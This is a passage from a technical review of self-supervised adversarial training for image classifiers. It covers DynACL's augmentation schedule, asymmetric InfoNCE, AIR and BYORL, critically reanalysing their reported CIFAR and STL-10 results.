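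They also measured the smallest distance between images of different classes. They augmented every training image 50 times and looked for the closest pair, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. If two images from different classes lie within 16/255 of each other, an attacker can make them identical by moving each up to 8/255, so no classifier can get both right. The smallest distance exceeds 16/255 under supervised augmentation but is close to zero under contrastive augmentation. This is probably because some photographs contain areas of pure black or white, and a tight crop can turn two of them into the same blank square.

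The class-distance result is weaker evidence than it looks because the minimum depends only on the closest pair among 2.5 million views (fifty copies of 50,000 images). A few blank crops would bring it to zero, and SimCLR learns good features despite such crops. The distribution gap describes the whole training set, so it is a more plausible cause of an eight-point loss. Strong augmentation also lowered robust accuracy when Luo and colleagues tried it in supervised adversarial training, so the problem isn't specific to contrastive losses.

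They also offer a theoretical argument. With high probability, the loss on test images satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{test}}[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aug}}[\phi_\gamma]+\epsilon_n ,$$

where $\rho$ limits the distance between the augmented and test distributions, $\phi_\gamma$ is the loss after an attack that pays a price $\gamma$ for changing the image, and $\epsilon_n$ allows for the finite number of training images. A larger $\rho$ raises the right-hand side. Luo and colleagues conclude that strong augmentation leads to larger test errors, but a looser upper limit only weakens the guarantee. The actual error could stay the same.

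### Testing a fixed augmentation strength

One possible remedy is to use a milder augmentation throughout training. To test this, Luo and colleagues defined a strength $s$ between 0 and 1 that controls cropping and colour changes together. The values below follow from their code.

| Strength $s$ | Smallest crop, share of image area | Chance of colour distortion | Largest change in brightness, contrast or saturation | Chance of turning grey |
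|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 95.5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The chance of mirroring an image is one half at every strength $s$. At $s=1$ the augmentations are ACL's usual ones, and at $s=0$ only mirroring remains.

The best compromise at a fixed augmentation strength was $s=0.5$, which gave 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack. That is 4.17 points above ordinary ACL but 4.44 points below the supervised network's 46.23%. Weaker augmentation reduced clean accuracy, as expected from SimCLR's dependence on colour distortion.

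### The schedule and the loss

DynACL starts with strong augmentation, so that the encoder first learns features that separate images well, and then lowers the strength so that later training images look more like test images. For epoch $t$ out of $T$, the strength is

$$s(t)=1-\left\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\right\rfloor\frac{K}{T},\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1 .$$

The brackets $\lfloor\,\cdot\,\rfloor$ round down to a whole number, so the strength stays constant for $K$ epochs and then drops by $K/T$. A second function determines how far the loss favours adversarial images:

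$$w(t)=\lambda\,(1-s(t)),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

The full loss is a reweighted version of ACL's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DynACL}}(t)=\big(1-w(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big(s(t)\big)+\big(1+w(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big(s(t)\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{clean}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ are the losses of ACL's clean and adversarial streams. Both depend on $s(t)$ because the augmentation creates the views before PGD perturbs them. The two weights add up to 2, and setting $\lambda=0$ gives ACL's equal weighting.

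By default DynACL trains for $T=1000$ epochs with $K=50$ and $\lambda=2/3$. The strength therefore falls by 0.05 every 50 epochs.

| Epochs | $s(t)$ | $w(t)$ | Weight of clean loss | Weight of adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50–99 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 250–299 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| 500–549 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 750–799 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
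| 950–999 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1.63 |

Luo and colleagues describe the strength as decaying to zero, but with their formula it ends at $K/T$, here 0.05, because the last epoch is numbered 999 and the strength would reach zero only at epoch 1,000. Their pseudocode instead numbers the epochs from 1 to $T$, which would give zero strength only in the final epoch. The practical difference is tiny, since at 0.05 the crop always keeps at least 95.5% of the image. At that strength, the adversarial loss has about four and a half times the weight of the clean loss.

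DynACL also uses two components from other contrastive methods. A momentum encoder is a second copy of the network whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first copy's. The stop-gradient operation treats one view's output as a fixed target, so training adjusts the network only through the other view. Neither is part of the scheduling, and an ablation described below measures their effect separately.

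### DynACL++: adversarial training on pseudo-labels

Like AdvCL, DynACL++ uses cluster labels to prepare the encoder for classification. But it waits until pretraining has finished, and it clusters the encoder's own features instead of those of a separate network. Luo and colleagues call this stage pseudo adversarial training. It has three steps:

1. K-means clustering of features from the clean branch gives every training image a pseudo-label.
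2. A linear classifier on top of the adversarial branch learns to predict the pseudo-labels from clean images. This takes 10 epochs, and the encoder stays frozen.
3. The encoder and classifier then train together for 25 epochs with the TRADES loss, again on the pseudo-labels.

The clusters come from the clean branch because its higher clean accuracy should make them match the real classes more closely. Steps 2 and 3 then use the adversarial branch, which resists attack. Step 2 trains only the classifier, following Kumar and colleagues (2022), who found that full fine-tuning can distort good pretrained features. A new classifier starts from random weights, and its early errors would disturb the encoder if both were trained together from the start.

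Step 3 closely resembles AFF, but it uses clusters produced by the encoder instead of the true class of each image. The classifier from steps 2 and 3 is not used in the final test, because SLF trains a new one on real labels. DynACL++ pretraining therefore still needs no labels, although the encoder has already been trained on a task similar to classification when SLF begins. The extra stage increased training time on a single GPU from 29.4 to 30.3 hours.

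DynACL++ has two versions. In the instructions for their code, Luo and colleagues recommend the version that keeps only the adversarial branch for SLF and ALF, and the version that keeps both branches for AFF and training with few labels. The SLF and AFF results for DynACL++ therefore come from two different encoders.

### What each change contributes

Luo and colleagues tested the schedule and the post-processing separately and together, using SLF on CIFAR-10.

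| Method | AutoAttack | 20-step PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.44 | 79.32 |
| ACL with post-processing | 43.24 | 45.48 | 77.40 |
| DynACL | 45.04 | 48.40 | 77.41 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 49.21 | 79.81 |

Together, the schedule and post-processing raise robust accuracy from 37.62% to 46.46%. Post-processing adds 5.62 points to ACL but only 1.42 to DynACL, so the two changes must partly correct the same weakness. Each change alone lowers clean accuracy by about two points, but with both, clean accuracy is half a point higher than ACL's.

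The DynACL row combines the augmentation schedule, the changing loss weights and two borrowed components, the momentum encoder and the stop-gradient operation. The borrowed components hardly affect robustness. Without them, the encoder reached 44.92% under AutoAttack, 0.12 points less than full DynACL. Its clean accuracy was 75.76%, against 77.41% for full DynACL. The schedule and weights alone lower clean accuracy by 3.56 points relative to ACL, and the borrowed components recover nearly half of that drop.

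Tests of the reweighting rate $\lambda$ help to separate the loss weights from the augmentation. All of these runs are for DynACL++.

| $\lambda$ | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights throughout) | 44.81 | 77.83 |
| 1/3 | 45.63 | 79.55 |
| 1/2 | 46.23 | 79.85 |
| 2/3 (default) | 46.46 | 79.81 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 80.46 |

Changing the weights adds 1.65 points of robust accuracy at the default rate. The run with $\lambda=0$, which keeps the augmentation schedule, scores 1.57 points higher than ACL with post-processing. The schedule therefore contributes about as much to DynACL++ as the loss weights do, even though the paper presents the schedule as the main idea. Giving the clean loss less weight also raises clean accuracy by about two points. This is odd, but SLF tests the adversarial branch, which the clean loss reaches only through the shared convolutions.

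The fixed-strength test supports the same conclusion. Halving the strength and keeping it fixed raises ACL from 37.62% to 41.79%, which is more than half of DynACL's improvement. The remaining three points or so come from the combination of gradually lowering the strength and changing the loss weights. Luo and colleagues did not test a fixed strength of 0.5 with changing loss weights. That test would show how much the gradual decline contributes.

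Other details of the schedule matter less. Robust accuracy for DynACL++ was 45.77% with $K=1$, 45.99% with $K=25$, 46.46% with $K=50$ and 45.79% with $K=100$. Luo and colleagues suggest that changing the augmentation too often prevents the encoder from adapting to each strength. However, the four settings also end at different strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and their accuracies differ by at most 0.69 points, so chance could explain the ranking. In another run, they stopped lowering the strength at epoch 700, when it reached 0.3. This gave 45.89% robust and 80.14% clean accuracy, so the final 300 epochs of weaker augmentation gained about half a point of robust accuracy and lost a third of a point of clean accuracy.

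In the same tests, a DynACL++ run with a schedule labelled "constant" scored 40.76% robust and 70.83% clean accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 43.24% and 77.40% scored by ACL with post-processing, which also keeps its augmentation constant. The low clean accuracy suggests that the DynACL++ run used a weak augmentation from the start. If so, using it as the baseline exaggerates the benefit of changing the augmentation during training.

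### Which supervised network DynACL++ beat

Luo and colleagues claim to be the first to show self-supervised adversarial training outperforming its supervised counterpart. They compare against Mądry's adversarial training on a ResNet-18, using training settings that Pang and colleagues had tuned in 2020. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy, with SLF for the pretrained encoders.

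| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 46.23 / 84.35 | 23.27 / 58.98 | 29.21 / 49.38 |
| ACL | 37.62 / 79.32 | 15.68 / 45.34 | 33.24 / 71.21 |
| DynACL | 45.04 / 77.41 | 19.25 / 45.73 | 46.59 / 69.67 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 / 79.81 | 20.05 / 52.26 | 47.21 / 70.93 |

On CIFAR-10, DynACL++ beats the supervised network by 0.23 points of robust accuracy but trails it by 4.54 points on clean images. DynACL without post-processing does not beat the supervised network. On CIFAR-100, the supervised network is more than three points ahead under attack. The large lead on STL-10 is due to the data as much as the method, since the dataset has only 5,000 labelled training images and a supervised network cannot use the 100,000 unlabelled ones. AdvCL had already come within two points of DynACL++ on STL-10.

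The supervised baseline was also far from the strongest available. Fang and colleagues call it "vanilla" and point to a supervised ResNet-18 from Sehwag and colleagues (2021) that reached 55.54% on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DynACL++. That network had additional training images from a generative model, so the comparison isn't like-for-like, but it shows what the same architecture could achieve with labels. Label-free results have also improved since. In 2025 Fang and colleagues reported 49.73% under SLF for 3SAT, which schedules the weight of the adversarial loss and attacks unaugmented images.

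Pretraining with DynACL still helps when labels are available to fine-tune the whole network. Under AFF, it reached 50.54%, compared with 48.96% for the supervised network after the same kind of fine-tuning. The procedures weren't quite identical, because Luo and colleagues passed clean images through the clean branch of DynACL and DynACL++ when generating the attack. DynACL++ reached 50.31%, so its post-processing brought no benefit here, possibly because fine-tuning on real labels supersedes the earlier training on pseudo-labels.

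On STL-10, the post-processing may even do harm. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DynACL-AIR, reports 45.64% under AFF for DynACL and 41.84% for DynACL++. Both methods score higher with a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning all the weights on a small labelled set evidently damages some of the robustness the encoder learned from unlabelled images.

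DynACL++ also improved on ACL when labels were scarce on CIFAR-10. With 1% of the labels, Luo and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.95% for DynACL++ and 45.65% for ACL. With 10% of the labels, DynACL++ rose to 48.56%, while ACL stayed about the same at 45.47%.

### Retests on other data and larger networks

Xu and colleagues downloaded the published DynACL encoders and repeated each fine-tuning run three times. Under SLF on CIFAR-10, they obtained 45.05% accuracy against AutoAttack, compared with 45.04% in the original paper, and their results for CIFAR-100 and STL-10 were equally close. Only clean accuracy under SLF on CIFAR-10 differed noticeably, at 75.39% instead of 77.41%. The standard deviation for robust accuracy was about 0.05 points, but this reflects only variation between fine-tuning runs. Repeating the pretraining from new random weights could produce larger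 differences.

Their tests with single attacks give no sign that DynACL hides its gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left it with 50.06% accuracy, while each of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack reduced it to between 45% and 47%. If the gradients were misleading, Square Attack would probably have lowered accuracy more than the others did.

After testing on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, Xu and colleagues suggest that ending with weak augmentation might make an encoder depend too much on its training set. With the mildest corruption on CIFAR-10, ACL scored 76.57% under SLF and DynACL 73.92%. At the highest severity, the scores were 62.78% and 62.51%. But DynACL was already 2.88 points behind on clean images in the same tests, so corruption did not widen the gap. The CIFAR-100 results support the suggestion somewhat more.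 Clean accuracy was nearly equal, and DynACL led by about one point under mild corruption but trailed by 1.22 points at the highest severity. After AFF, DynACL was slightly ahead of ACL at every severity on both datasets.

Transfer to a different dataset tests the same concern more directly. The table shows SLF results from Xu and colleagues, again with accuracy under AutoAttack before clean accuracy.

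| Pretraining → test | ACL | DynACL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 9.98 / 32.61 | 11.01 / 27.66 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 25.41 / 56.53 | 28.52 / 52.45 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 18.72 / 60.90 | 25.23 / 59.12 |
| CIFAR-100 → STL-10 | 21.77 / 46.19 | 23.17 / 47.54 |

DynACL is more robust than ACL in every pair, but its advantage is usually much smaller than the 7.42 points on CIFAR-10. When the encoder comes from CIFAR-10, DynACL's clean accuracy is four to five points lower than ACL's. Someone using DynACL on unfamiliar images would therefore give up some clean accuracy for a modest gain in robustness.

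Larger networks help only a little. On CIFAR-10, DynACL reached 47.01% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-34 and 47.19% with a ResNet-50. A Wide-ResNet-28-10 reached only 41.13%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small batches of 128 images that their GPU memory allowed. They also trained DynACL on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels. It reached 57.15% with a ResNet-18 and 58.98% with a ResNet-50. They did not train ACL on Imagenette, so these results show that DynACL works on larger photographs but not how much the schedule helps there.

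Supervised adversarial training has a further weakness that DynACL avoids. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, a supervised network's robust accuracy on test images began to fall after about 100 epochs and eventually dropped by 12%, while DynACL's was still rising after 2,000 epochs. Their training curves show that ACL's robust accuracy also keeps rising throughout its 1,000 epochs, so DynACL's schedule is unlikely to explain the difference, although they present it as a surprising property of DynACL.

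## Changes to the contrastive loss: asymmetric InfoNCE and adversarial invariant regularisation

DynACL changes the training images and the weights of ACL's two losses, but not the contrastive loss itself. Asymmetric InfoNCE (2022) and adversarial invariant regularisation (AIR, 2023) both modify that loss. Asymmetric InfoNCE changes how strongly clean and adversarial views pull and push on each other. AIR adds a penalty when an image's similarity to its own views depends on the augmentation it received. Both can be added to an existing method such as AdvCL without changing its attack.

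### Why a clean view should not follow its adversarial copy

In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, Yu and colleagues describe a conflict they call identity confusion. Suppose PGD has perturbed a photograph of a ship until its features lie close to those of a truck in the same batch. The contrastive loss pulls the clean ship towards its adversarial copy, which is now near the truck, while pushing the clean ship away from the truck. The two gradients partly cancel, and the clean features may become less useful.

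Robust training does need the two versions of the ship to end up close together, but it matters which one moves. If the adversarial features return to the clean ones, the encoder has corrected its mistake. If the clean features move towards the adversarial ones, the mistake spreads to unperturbed images. Cosine similarity moves both equally, so Yu and colleagues replace it with

$$\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i,z_j)=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_i,z_j)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_j,z_i).$$

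Here $\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(a,b)$ is the cosine similarity with $b$ frozen, so training moves only $a$ towards $b$. Both terms have the same value, so $\alpha$ changes how the gradient is divided between the two views without changing the size of the loss. If $z_i$ is clean and $z_j$ adversarial, $\alpha=0.2$ gives the clean view a fifth of the gradient weight and the adversarial view four fifths. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ restores the symmetric loss.

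Adversarial images then act as weak positives, or "inferior positives" in the paper's terms. With $\ell^{\alpha}$ for InfoNCE computed with $\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{weak}}=\sum_i\sum_{j\in P(i)}\ell^{0.5}(x_i,x_j)+\gamma\sum_i\sum_{j\in P(i)}\ell^{\alpha}(x_i,x_j^{\mathrm{adv}}).$$

Pairs of clean views keep the symmetric loss, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the pairs that contain an adversarial view.

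Yu and colleagues tested fixed values of $\alpha$ on a simplified AdvCL with two clean augmented views and one adversarial view of the original image. Values below 0.5 improved both clean and robust accuracy, although performance began to decline once $\alpha$ dropped below 0.2. At $\alpha=1$, where only the clean view moves, the encoder collapsed and gave every image the same features. They take this collapse as confirmation of identity confusion. It shows that moving the clean view can be destructive, but no practical method uses that setting, so the improvement just below 0.5 is better evidence that the ordinary loss causes identity confusion.

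The final method adjusts $\alpha$ during training:

$$\alpha=\alpha_{\min}+(d_{\max}-d)\,\frac{0.5-\alpha_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}},$$

where $d$ is the current distance between the features of an image and those of its adversarial view. A warm-up period with fixed $\alpha$ measures the average distance, which becomes $d_{\max}$. As the encoder becomes more robust, $d$ shrinks and $\alpha$ rises towards 0.5, on the reasoning that a perturbation that barely moves the features is just another augmentation.

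### Adversarial images as hard negatives

The other treatment pushes an adversarial image harder away from the images it has come to resemble. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by a weight that grows with similarity, $w_{i,k}=\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)$. In the worked example for RoCL, the attacked view had similarities of 0.6 and 0.1 to two negatives, which gave terms of 3.32 and 1.22 in the ordinary loss. The nearer negative therefore supplied 73% of the total. The weight squares both terms and raises that share to 88%. All similar pairs in the batch get this extra weight, so an adversarial view is weighted more heavily only to the extent that the attack has moved it towards another image.

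A similar negative may also be a different photograph of the same kind of object, which the encoder should not push away. Yu and colleagues therefore estimate how much of the total comes from such images and subtract it. The sum over negatives in the loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\pi}\Big(\sum_{k\in N(i)} w_{i,k}\,e^{\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i,z_k)/\tau}-\frac{N}{M}\,\pi\sum_{j\in P(i)}e^{\mathrm{sim}^{\alpha}(z_i,z_j)/\tau}\Big),$$

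for $N$ negatives and $M$ positives. The positives stand in for other images of the same class. The constant $\pi$ is the assumed chance that two random images share a class, which would be 0.1 for CIFAR-10. The user has to choose it without labels.

The correction helps only when combined with the weights. Under SLF, AdvCL alone reached 51.00% accuracy against PGD, and adding both raised this to 52.96%. Adding only the weights gave 51.61%. Adding only the correction lowered accuracy against PGD to 50.01% and clean accuracy from 81.35% to 76.93%.

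### What asymmetric InfoNCE gains

Yu and colleagues applied the new losses to RoCL and AdvCL. The table gives SLF accuracy in per cent for AdvCL.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCL | 81.35 | 51.00 | 43.48 | 47.98 | 27.99 | 19.57 |
| With weak positives | 82.37 | 52.33 | 43.57 | 49.48 | 28.84 | 19.80 |
| With hard negatives | 81.34 | 52.61 | 43.68 | 49.44 | 29.01 | 21.23 |
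| With both | 83.15 | 52.65 | 42.92 | 50.59 | 29.12 | 21.43 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined loss raises accuracy by 1.65 points under PGD but lowers it by 0.56 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it raises accuracy under both attacks, mostly because of the hard negatives. After full fine-tuning, the combined loss raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.70 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.60 points on CIFAR-100.

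The PGD gains look larger for RoCL. With SLF, the combined loss raised PGD accuracy from 38.98% to 42.96% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.49% to 22.54% on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose by 1.85 and 4.03 points, respectively. Under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-100 gain was only one point. With ALF on CIFAR-10, the combined loss raised PGD accuracy by 3.08 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 31.81% to 30.37%. Much of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from images that AutoAttack breaks but PGD does not.

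Xu and colleagues later ran AdvCL with and without asymmetric InfoNCE, using the original code. With it, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.58% to 42.68%, and clean accuracy rose from 80.78% to 83.18%. These results agree with the original AutoAttack tests on CIFAR-10 and suggest that the main benefit on that dataset is higher clean accuracy. They also fit the claim that identity confusion damages clean features.

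The evidence for better transfer is weaker. Yu and colleagues pretrained on CIFAR images and tested on STL-10, with PGD as the only attack. With CIFAR-10 pretraining, the combined loss raised AdvCL's clean accuracy under SLF from 64.45% to 67.19% but lowered its robust accuracy from 37.25% to 37.00%. Hard negatives alone raised clean accuracy by 0.79 points and robust accuracy by 0.93. With CIFAR-100 pretraining, the combined loss raised both by a little over one point.

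On two V100 GPUs, the combined loss raised the stripped-down AdvCL's training time only slightly, from 96 to 101 seconds per epoch, with the extra time spent measuring distances for $\alpha$. This version scored 81.19% on clean images and 51.31% under PGD, almost the same as full AdvCL, which took 182 seconds per epoch. Asymmetric InfoNCE can apparently replace AdvCL's high-frequency view and pseudo-labels in little more than half the training time, though Yu and colleagues did not check this comparison with AutoAttack.

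### What AIR keeps constant

Xu and colleagues base AIR on the assumption that each image combines content, such as the object it shows, with style, such as its colouring and framing. They also assume that content and style vary independently and that only content determines the class. If augmentation changes only the style, the encoder should relate an augmented image to its original in the same way whichever augmentation it received. Mitrovic and colleagues applied this idea to ordinary contrastive learning in 2021, and AIR extends it to adversarial images.

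The assumption is only roughly true. A tight crop can remove the object, and colour sometimes helps to identify a class. Xu and colleagues also use the unaugmented photograph as a stand-in for pure content, although it has a style of its own.

The standard term of the penalty compares two augmentations of a batch $B$. For augmentation $u$, it measures the similarity between each original image $x$ and its augmented view $x^u$, then turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1:

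$$p_u(x)=\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_x,z_{x^u})/\tau)}{\sum_{x'\in B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_{x'},z_{x'^u})/\tau)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{std}}=\sum_{x\in B}p_1(x)\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}.$$

For example, suppose a batch has two images and the temperature is 0.5. Under the first augmentation, both images have similarity 0.9 to their originals, so their shares are equal. Under the second, one stays at 0.9 and the other drops to 0.5, which changes the shares to 69% and 31% and gives a penalty of 0.08. If both had dropped to 0.5, the shares would still be equal and the penalty would be zero. The term therefore penalises an augmentation that affects some images more than others. The contrastive loss is still needed to pull views towards their originals, because this term does not do that by itself.

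The adversarial term involves two similarities for each augmentation. One, with shares $q_u(x)$, compares the original image with the adversarial view $\tilde{x}^u$. The other, with shares $r_u(x)$, compares that adversarial view with the clean augmented view it came from. AIR multiplies them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}=\sum_{x\in B}q_1(x)\,r_1(x)\,\log\frac{q_1(x)\,r_1(x)}{q_2(x)\,r_2(x)}.$$

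The complete objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACL}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{std}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, with $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.5$. Each image needs one extra pass through the network, for its unaugmented version.

Xu and colleagues derive the product by treating the path from an image to its adversarial version to its identity as a chain of probabilities. A full calculation would sum over all the adversarial images the attack might produce. The similarity shares are also not the probabilities of an attack's outcomes, and their products do not add up to 1, so the adversarial term is not strictly a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The causal argument motivates the penalty but does not prove that minimising it makes the encoder ignore style.

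The code published in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards Robust Foundation Models* passes a distribution to PyTorch's Kullback–Leibler divergence function where the function expects the distribution's logarithm. The standard term therefore becomes $\sum_x p_2(x)\,(\log p_2(x)-p_1(x))$, in which $p_1$ hardly matters for a batch of 512. Minimising this term makes all images in the batch about equally similar to their augmented views. An encoder that did this would also satisfy the invariance condition, but the term no longer measures the difference between two augmentations. If the experiments used the same lines, they tested a different penalty from the one in the paper.

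### AIR's effect on ACL and DynACL

The table gives Xu and colleagues' SLF results, with accuracy under AutoAttack before clean accuracy.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.39 / 78.27 | 15.78 / 45.70 | 35.80 / 67.90 |
| ACL-AIR | 38.89 / 80.03 | 16.14 / 49.75 | 36.94 / 68.91 |
| DynACL | 45.05 / 75.39 | 19.31 / 45.67 | 46.49 / 69.59 |
| DynACL-AIR | 45.17 / 78.08 | 20.45 / 46.84 | 47.66 / 72.30 |

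The CIFAR-10 gain for ACL is unlikely to come from chance differences between training runs. Xu and colleagues trained encoders with many combinations of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The twelve that used the adversarial term scored between 38.24% and 38.89% under AutoAttack, while the three that used only the standard term scored between 37.04% and 37.55%, close to ACL's 37.39%. Nearly all the benefit comes from the adversarial term, which reached 38.70% robust and 79.96% clean accuracy when used alone at $\lambda_2=0.5$.

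Adding AIR barely changes DynACL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fang and colleagues list 45.04% for DynACL and 45.17% for DynACL-AIR, without any measure of variation. Xu and colleagues' own tests show a gap of 0.12 points, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for each method over three fine-tuning runs. The gap is larger than the usual scatter from fine-tuning, but neither paper reports the variation between pretraining runs. Among the twelve ACL encoders with the adversarial term, modest changes in the penalty weights moved robust accuracy by up to 0.65 points. A gap of 0.13 is therefore no evidence that AIR makes DynACL more robust on CIFAR-10.

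DynACL-AIR's gain in clean accuracy is 2.69 points over Xu and colleagues' retest of DynACL, but only 0.67 over the 77.41% that Luo and colleagues reported. DynACL-AIR omits DynACL's momentum encoder and stop-gradient operation, so the closest match is Luo and colleagues' run without those components. Compared with that run, DynACL-AIR gains 0.25 points of robust accuracy and 2.32 points of clean accuracy.

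AIR improves DynACL's robustness more on other datasets, by 1.14 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.17 on STL-10. The gain on STL-10 rises to 2.46 points after full fine-tuning. On Imagenette, where Xu and colleagues trained both versions themselves, AIR added 1.19 points with a ResNet-18 and 1.12 with a ResNet-50. Since robustness rose in all of these comparisons, AIR probably improves it slightly, even though no one has repeated the pretraining.

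Adding AIR to AdvCL raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.58% to 43.24%. When AdvCL already used asymmetric InfoNCE, AIR added only 0.16 points. Clean accuracy rose by about 0.8 points in both cases.

### Does ignoring style help on unfamiliar images?

If AIR makes features independent of style, it should help most when the test images look different from the training images. In four tests of transfer between datasets with SLF, AIR raised ACL's clean accuracy by 4.0 to 6.8 points and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 to 2.6 points. DynACL gained 0.7 to 3.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.1 to 1.4 points of robust accuracy.

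Part of the gain in robust accuracy from adding AIR to DynACL may depend on the fine-tuning settings. Xu and colleagues repeated some transfer tests with AutoLoRa, which chooses the learning rate and other settings automatically. For transfer from CIFAR-10 to STL-10 under SLF, DynACL-AIR's lead over DynACL under AutoAttack fell from 1.36 points with the usual settings to 0.07 points (29.75% against 29.68%). Its lead in clean accuracy remained at about two points.

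Results on ordinary corrupted images give less support to the causal explanation. On CIFAR-10 under SLF, AIR raised DynACL's accuracy by 2.69 points on clean images and 2.70 under the mildest corruption, but by only 0.78 under the most severe. ACL's gains also shrank as corruption worsened on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The exception was DynACL on CIFAR-100, which gained slightly more under severe corruption. Most of the improvement on corrupted images therefore seems to come from better clean accuracy. The results support using AIR to raise clean accuracy and, for ACL, transfer, but they don't show that independence from style causes these gains.

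## Robust pretraining without negative examples: BYORL and 3SAT

BYORL (2021) and 3SAT (2025) use no negatives, unlike RoCL, ACL and the methods derived from them, which compare each view with about a thousand or more. Both build on BYOL, whose loss rewards only agreement between views of the same image. An encoder can satisfy such a loss by giving every image the same features. Adversarial training increases the pull toward this useless solution, because no attack can change constant features.

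### How BYOL learns from positives alone

Grill, Strub and colleagues introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020). It trains two networks side by side. The online network consists of an encoder, a projector and a further small network called the predictor. The target network has its own encoder and projector but no predictor. BYOL makes two augmented views of an image, $v$ and $v'$, passes one through each network, and trains the online network to predict the target network's output:

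$$L_{\mathrm{BYOL}} = 2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa_\theta(v),\,\gamma_\xi(v')\big).$$

Here $\kappa_\theta$ is the whole online network, with weights $\theta$, and $\gamma_\xi$ is the target network, with weights $\xi$. The loss is 0 when the two outputs point the same way and 4 when they point in opposite directions. BYOL also computes the loss with the two views swapped and adds the two results.

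Gradient descent changes only $\theta$. After each training step, the target network's weights move slightly towards the online network's:

$$\xi \leftarrow \eta\,\xi + (1-\eta)\,\theta .$$

At BYORL's starting value of $\eta=0.996$, the influence of any past set of online weights halves about every 173 steps, which is less than two passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 512. The online network is therefore trained to match a smoothed version of its recent past. DynACL takes its momentum encoder from this part of BYOL.

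BYOL's loss does not rule out constant features, but in practice the slowly updated target network and the predictor prevent them. Grill and colleagues found BYOL less sensitive to the choice of augmentation than contrastive methods, and they suspect this is because it uses no negatives. This could matter for robust pretraining, given the evidence from DynACL that heavy augmentation lowers robust accuracy.

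### BYORL's attack and loss

Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, add adversarial training to BYOL. They call the result BYORL, for "bootstrap your own robust latents". The target network receives the clean view $v'$. The attack then perturbs the other view so that the online network's prediction differs as much as possible from the target's output:

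$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa_\theta(v+\delta),\,\gamma_\xi(v')\big).$$

The outer step updates $\theta$ to reduce

$$L_{\mathrm{BYORL}}(v,v') = 2-2\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\kappa_\theta(v+\delta^{*}),\,\gamma_\xi(v')\big).$$

BYORL then swaps the views, runs a second attack on $v'$ and adds the second loss. (The paper's formula for the PGD update has a plus sign where lowering the similarity needs a minus.)

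Suppose an attack lowers the similarity between a view and its positive from 0.8 to 0.3. The BYOL loss rises from 0.4 to 1.4, regardless of the other images in the batch. In the worked example for RoCL, part of the increase in loss came from the view's growing similarity to a negative. In BYORL, moving toward another image does not in itself raise the loss, so the attack may push the features in a direction where no other image lies.

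Gowal and colleagues tried two other arrangements. In one, the attack went through the target network. This made training less stable because the online network received only clean images, so its batch normalisation statistics did not suit adversarial ones. In the other, the online network processed both the clean and the perturbed version of a view, and the loss also rewarded agreement between these two predictions, which raised the risk of collapse. In the final version, the online network receives only perturbed images and the target network only clean ones, so BYORL needs no separate normalisation for the two kinds of image.

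### Why the training attack has to be strong

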